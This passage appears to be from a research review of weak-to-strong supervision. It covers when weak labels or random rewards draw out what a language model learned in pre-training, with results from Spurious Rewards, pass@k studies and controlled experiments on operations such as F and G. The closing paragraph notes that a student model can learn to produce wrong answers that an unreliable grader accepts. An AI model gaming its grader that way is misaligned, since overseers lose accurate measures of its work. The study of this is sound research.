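This failure, which can be mistaken for missing knowledge, occurred because Llama had no indication that the person wanted poems with the word "sun". Llama certainly knows the word and could pick out the poems that contain it. A weak supervisor could have supplied the missing indication. If the supervisor preferred the sun poem 70% of the time, a student trained on a few hundred of its labels would probably learn the pattern, even though 30% of the labels were wrong. Even a student that already has the knowledge may therefore need weak labels to show which of its concepts to use.

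That information matters even when the wanted concept is as familiar as truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) added distractions to the mathematics task. When the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than two, which suggests that the character's agreement was the most salient distraction to the model.

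They found a similar effect in political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Every method labelled the statements by leaning when the prompt was about leaning, and nearly all of them still followed leaning more closely than accuracy when the prompt was about accuracy. The model had both concepts, but the methods mostly found the more salient one.

One possible remedy is to train the model on easy questions that people can answer correctly. Canavan and colleagues tested such methods, alone and combined with unsupervised ones, and none was reliable. Burns and colleagues had earlier found that models trained on correctly solved easy chess puzzles often improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes worse.

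Canavan and colleagues did not test any fine-tuning, so it is unclear how far their results apply to weak-to-strong training. Weak labels should help if the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to the distraction, but could hurt if the supervisor is prone to the same confusion, for example if human raters mark statements as true because they agree with the political view expressed.

A model may also give no sign that it lacks an answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct label. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. On their measure, a method equally confident about both would score about 50%, and every method without correct labels for the task scored below 60%. Value judgements differ somewhat from questions about a concept the model never learned, but the result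 suggests that developers should not rely on low confidence to reveal a missing concept.

### Removing a concept from pre-training

The cleanest test would be to pre-train two copies of a model on the same text, but with everything about one concept removed for one copy, and then train both on the same weak labels. No published experiment appears to have done this. The checkpoint study comes closest among language models, but an early checkpoint lacks nearly everything the final model knows, including most of its grammar, so its failure cannot be attributed to the absence of any one concept.

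*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a way to run many controlled experiments within a single pre-training run, which makes cost less of an obstacle. The researchers applied it to OLMo-2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, and training loss stayed very close to the original model's. They note that such experiments are still rare and suspect this is because developers worry about disrupting training.

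Removing the concept completely would be harder. A model could learn a concept like honesty from stories and arguments that never name it, so a narrow subject, such as the rules of an obscure game, would work better. Researchers would also need to fine-tune the whole network and measure the strong ceiling for both copies. If the copy without the concept did well with correct labels but only matched its supervisor with weak labels, that would be strong evidence that prior knowledge is what lets a student correct its supervisor. If it did badly with both, the concept would have been too hard to learn from the fine-tuning data. If it beat its supervisor by as much as the other copy did, prior knowledge of that concept would not have been necessary.

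## Can weak supervision add knowledge the strong model lacks?

Weak supervision might give the student some of the supervisor's knowledge, as well as eliciting what the student already knows. A weaker model can be right where a stronger one is wrong, because the two learned from different data. GPT-2 learned facts about invented people from simulated experts, so this kind of transfer is possible. It is less clear how much it contributes when both models have had ordinary pre-training.

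### Complementary knowledge

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use the term complementary knowledge for what one model knows and the other doesn't. They expected students to gain most from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. Their measure starts from how often two models are both right or both wrong, which is high for any two accurate models. Two models that are each 90% accurate and err independently will match on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. The measure therefore corrects for chance:

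similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two models matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 experiments. They measured each student's gain from its own starting accuracy, not from its supervisor's. Gains were smaller on tasks where supervisor and student made similar mistakes, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models. With those differences held constant, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explains about 12% of the remaining variation in gains.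 Similarity can be measured before training, unlike misfit. The researchers also dropped three supervisors whose labels had made students worse on some tasks, so the correlation describes supervisors that were good enough to help.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, they fine-tuned another copy of each strong model on correct labels. They then sorted the test questions by whether this copy got them right and whether the supervisor did. The table shows the weakly supervised student's accuracy on each group.

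| | Copy trained on correct labels is right | Copy trained on correct labels is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor is right | about 97% | 42.2% |
| Supervisor is wrong | 71.9% | about 12% |

Goel and colleagues attribute the 71.9% to elicitation, because the supervisor could not have taught those answers, and the 42.2% to complementary knowledge. But the 42.2% applies to far fewer questions. On average, the supervisor was right on 79.2% of questions, the copy on 86.3%, and at least one of them on 89.2%. The supervisor alone was therefore right on about 3% of questions, and the copy alone on about 10%. The student's correct answers add about one point to its accuracy in the first group and about seven in the second.

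Even that one point may be partly luck. Goel and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a different random half of the data changes about 11% of a model's predictions. If this holds for the strong model and its overall accuracy stays the same, half of those changes turn wrong answers into right ones. That would correct 5.5 of its 13.7 points of error, or about 40%, without a supervisor. The student's 12% accuracy on questions that both models got wrong suggests that such corrections are much rarer on hard questions, so they could be more common on questions the supervisor can answer. Training a second copy of the strong model on the other half of the correct labels would show how many of those questions it gets right by itself.

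Goel and colleagues propose the 89.2% as a new ceiling, arguing that an ideal student would combine both models' knowledge. The students averaged 82.5%, so this ceiling lowers the performance gap recovered from 0.46 to 0.33. The ceiling is very generous because it assumes that the student can tell which model to trust on every question. A supervisor that guessed at random would be right on half of the yes-or-no questions that the strong model gets wrong, so the same method would give a ceiling of 93%.

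Future supervisors may have less knowledge to add to the strong model. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the errors of more capable models overlap more, even when the models come from different developers.

### Rewards with no information in them

Researchers can use reinforcement learning to study supervision that contains less information than a label. For mathematics, the model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question if all its answers receive the same reward.

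Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
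| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned at random contain no mathematical information, so whatever improved the score must already have been in the model. The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

Shao and colleagues suggest that training reinforced a behaviour the model had learned in pre-training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Its answers with code were right about 61% of the time, compared with at most 35% for those without. After training, even with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of answers. Making it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the scores of the Llama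 and OLMo models, which had no comparable skill.

In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the rule restricts only decreases. A word with a probability of 0.5 can fall only to 0.4 or rise only to 0.6. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

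Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but argue that it brought out memorised answers. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed no problems word for word on a benchmark published after its release. They then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these, while random rewards produced unstable results and no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports their account by identifying layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall.

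Under both explanations, weak supervision draws out something the strong model learned in pre-training. This could help with problems that nobody has solved if it is a dormant skill, but not if it is a memorised answer.

Leakage does not explain every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two tasks, although the model almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B and found gains on newly generated word problems. The earliest checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later checkpoints improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random rewards. Once the model entered mid-training, a stage with more carefully chosen and task-focused text, random rewards could also produce large gains.

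Another of their tests suggests that random rewards can bring out a general approach to problems, not just particular answers. They replaced the training questions with random strings but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

Mao and colleagues summarise a different account from *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which holds that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that accurate models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They tested this by training two neighbouring checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. When both trained on the earlier checkpoint's answers, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When both trained on the later checkpoint's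 answers, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Because the answers and rewards were the same within each comparison, the difference in gains must come from what the two checkpoints had already learned.

Results with random rewards vary greatly between runs, and the most striking gains come from the best runs. Developers would need some correct answers to identify the best run, and those answers would supply the information that the random rewards lack. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes the cause of the gains as an open question.

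Mao and colleagues' results with correct rewards bear more directly on how much pre-training a student needs. Two checkpoints each scored 3.5% before training, but in their best runs one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. A model's current accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to what it has learned and could use after further training.

### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

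If correct rewards also worked only by bringing out existing abilities, a base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a problem will usually fail the first time, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

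Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few attempts, but worse when given many. The trained models' solutions were also of a kind that the base models already produced. They conclude that the base model limits what this training can achieve, but found that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's written solutions, can add new patterns of reasoning. Weak labels, like the solutions used in distillation, can contain answers that the model being trained would not have written.

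*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, and its individual attempts succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. It could already solve these problems and only needed to choose a good answer more often. In a longer training run, however, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% after seeming to level off, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

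Pass@k can overstate what a base model knows, because a model that guesses enough times will sometimes get the right number by chance. It can also understate what the model knows, because a model that fails in 1,000 attempts might still succeed if given a million.

Liu and colleagues disagree in their 2025 paper on ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), they argue that a model trained for longer can solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Experiments on ordinary language models cannot easily settle the disagreement, because researchers rarely know everything in the pre-training text. Several groups have therefore built tasks in which they control what the model learns first.

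### Experiments that control what the model learned first

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning raised success within 128 attempts only when pre-training had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. They suggest this explains the conflicting results. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and coding, which pre-training covers heavily, while studies that found new abilities often used artificial tasks with little coverage.

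Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented language in which certain strings of letters contract to a single letter. During pre-training, it saw only one-step changes, such as "ae" to "c" or "bc" to "a". In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to one letter, and earned a reward if its output was in the right format and ended with the right letter. On harder problems, a step-by-step solution exceeded the output limit, so the model needed shortcuts.

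The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for example turning "bae" directly into "a". The model had learned the steps in pre-training, but the complete solutions were new in practice.

This was a favourable case for reinforcement learning. The base model could already do each individual step and lacked only the room to write them all out. It could also earn rewards from the start, because 60% of the training problems were easy enough to solve step by step. It solved half of similar test problems within 64 attempts.

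The model also needed practice during pre-training at carrying out sequences of steps, beyond knowing each step. When contractions rarely followed one another in the pre-training data, the model never reliably learned the shortcuts. Raising the number of contractions without making them follow one another more often did not help.

Abdulsalam and colleagues got similar results with Qwen3-4B. They first taught the model single steps for simplifying logic circuits. It then rarely solved problems that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each problem.

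*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), the most recent of these studies, separates whether a model knows the parts of a solution from whether it ever produces the whole. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. For example, F turns 52718 into 27185, and G then turns 27185 into 57185. Each problem requires two to four operations, including at least one F and one G.

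Qu trained three small models, some on F alone and some on both operations, with or without examples that combined them. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. Each cell below shows the share of test problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, followed by its single-attempt success rate afterwards.

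| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, plus 300 combined examples | 3% → 17% | 2% → 23% | 9% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 18% → 45% | 63% → 98% | 7% → 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 89% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 53% → 87% |

Models trained on F and G carried out each operation almost perfectly on its own, but two of the three learned nothing from the rewards because they never produced a complete solution. A hundred combined examples were enough for them to start learning. The third model, Gemma, improved without these examples. Qu found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 out of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for it to learn from the rewards.

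Qu describes an earlier experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions separately, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to combine the two. The new experiment suggests that this works only if the model occasionally combines them by itself. The models that saw G only in combined examples could use it within some solutions but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone, so a test of separate skills can miss knowledge that a model can use.

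### How a correct reward differs from a biased label

Unlike a biased label, a correct reward never pulls the student towards a supervisor's mistakes. But it can reinforce only what the student has already produced. If the student solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts and writes 16 answers to each of 2,000 such problems, it will produce about three correct answers. If it succeeds only once in ten million attempts, it will almost certainly produce none, and every reward will be zero.

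Labels can bring out a rare behaviour much faster than rewards can, because they show the student what to aim for. In the two-persona example, each of the supervisor's flawed answers multiplied the odds on the pirate persona by about 1.7. If the model talked like a pirate only once in 10,000 replies, about 17 such answers in the prompt would raise that probability to one half. With rewards alone, developers would have to sample 10,000 replies on average to get one they could reinforce. Prior knowledge matters in both cases, but halving the behaviour's initial frequency doubles the number of replies needed to find one to reward, while adding only one or two examples to the prompt.

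Labels can also supply an answer the student would never produce. If a model does not know who played Billy the Kid, rewards can discourage "John Wayne" but may never reinforce "Paul Newman", because the model may never give that answer. A label can provide the name directly. The finding that reinforcement learning needs some initial success therefore does not show that learning from weak labels needs it too.

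The difference between rewards and correct labels almost disappears on yes-or-no questions, which make up most of the language tasks in weak-to-strong experiments. If "yes" earns no reward, the answer must be "no", so the reward contains the same information as a correct label. Even a network with random weights would be right about half the time. The need for prior success becomes a serious obstacle when an answer is long and many steps must all be right, as in a proof or a computer program. A language model with random weights would have practically no chance of writing one.

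The student still doesn't need to be able to solve the hardest problems before training. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, it learned from easier problems and then solved harder ones that had not appeared in training. For reward-based training on long answers, these experiments suggest that a large enough network is not sufficient, and that the student must also know most of the component steps, have some practice at joining them, and succeed occasionally on at least some of the training problems.

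How developers use successful answers also matters. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method that fine-tunes the model only on its successful solutions. The simpler method improved faster at first but then levelled off. A solution can reach the right result despite an invalid step, and fine-tuning on it teaches that step too, much as naive fine-tuning on weak labels can teach a supervisor's errors. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures than in successes.

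All of this assumes that the rewards are correct. A weak supervisor that grades answers will sometimes reward wrong ones, and a student can learn to produce the mistakes that its grader accepts. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a model must produce such a mistake before it can exploit it. A more capable student is therefore more likely to find both correct solutions and wrong ones that an unreliable grader will accept.
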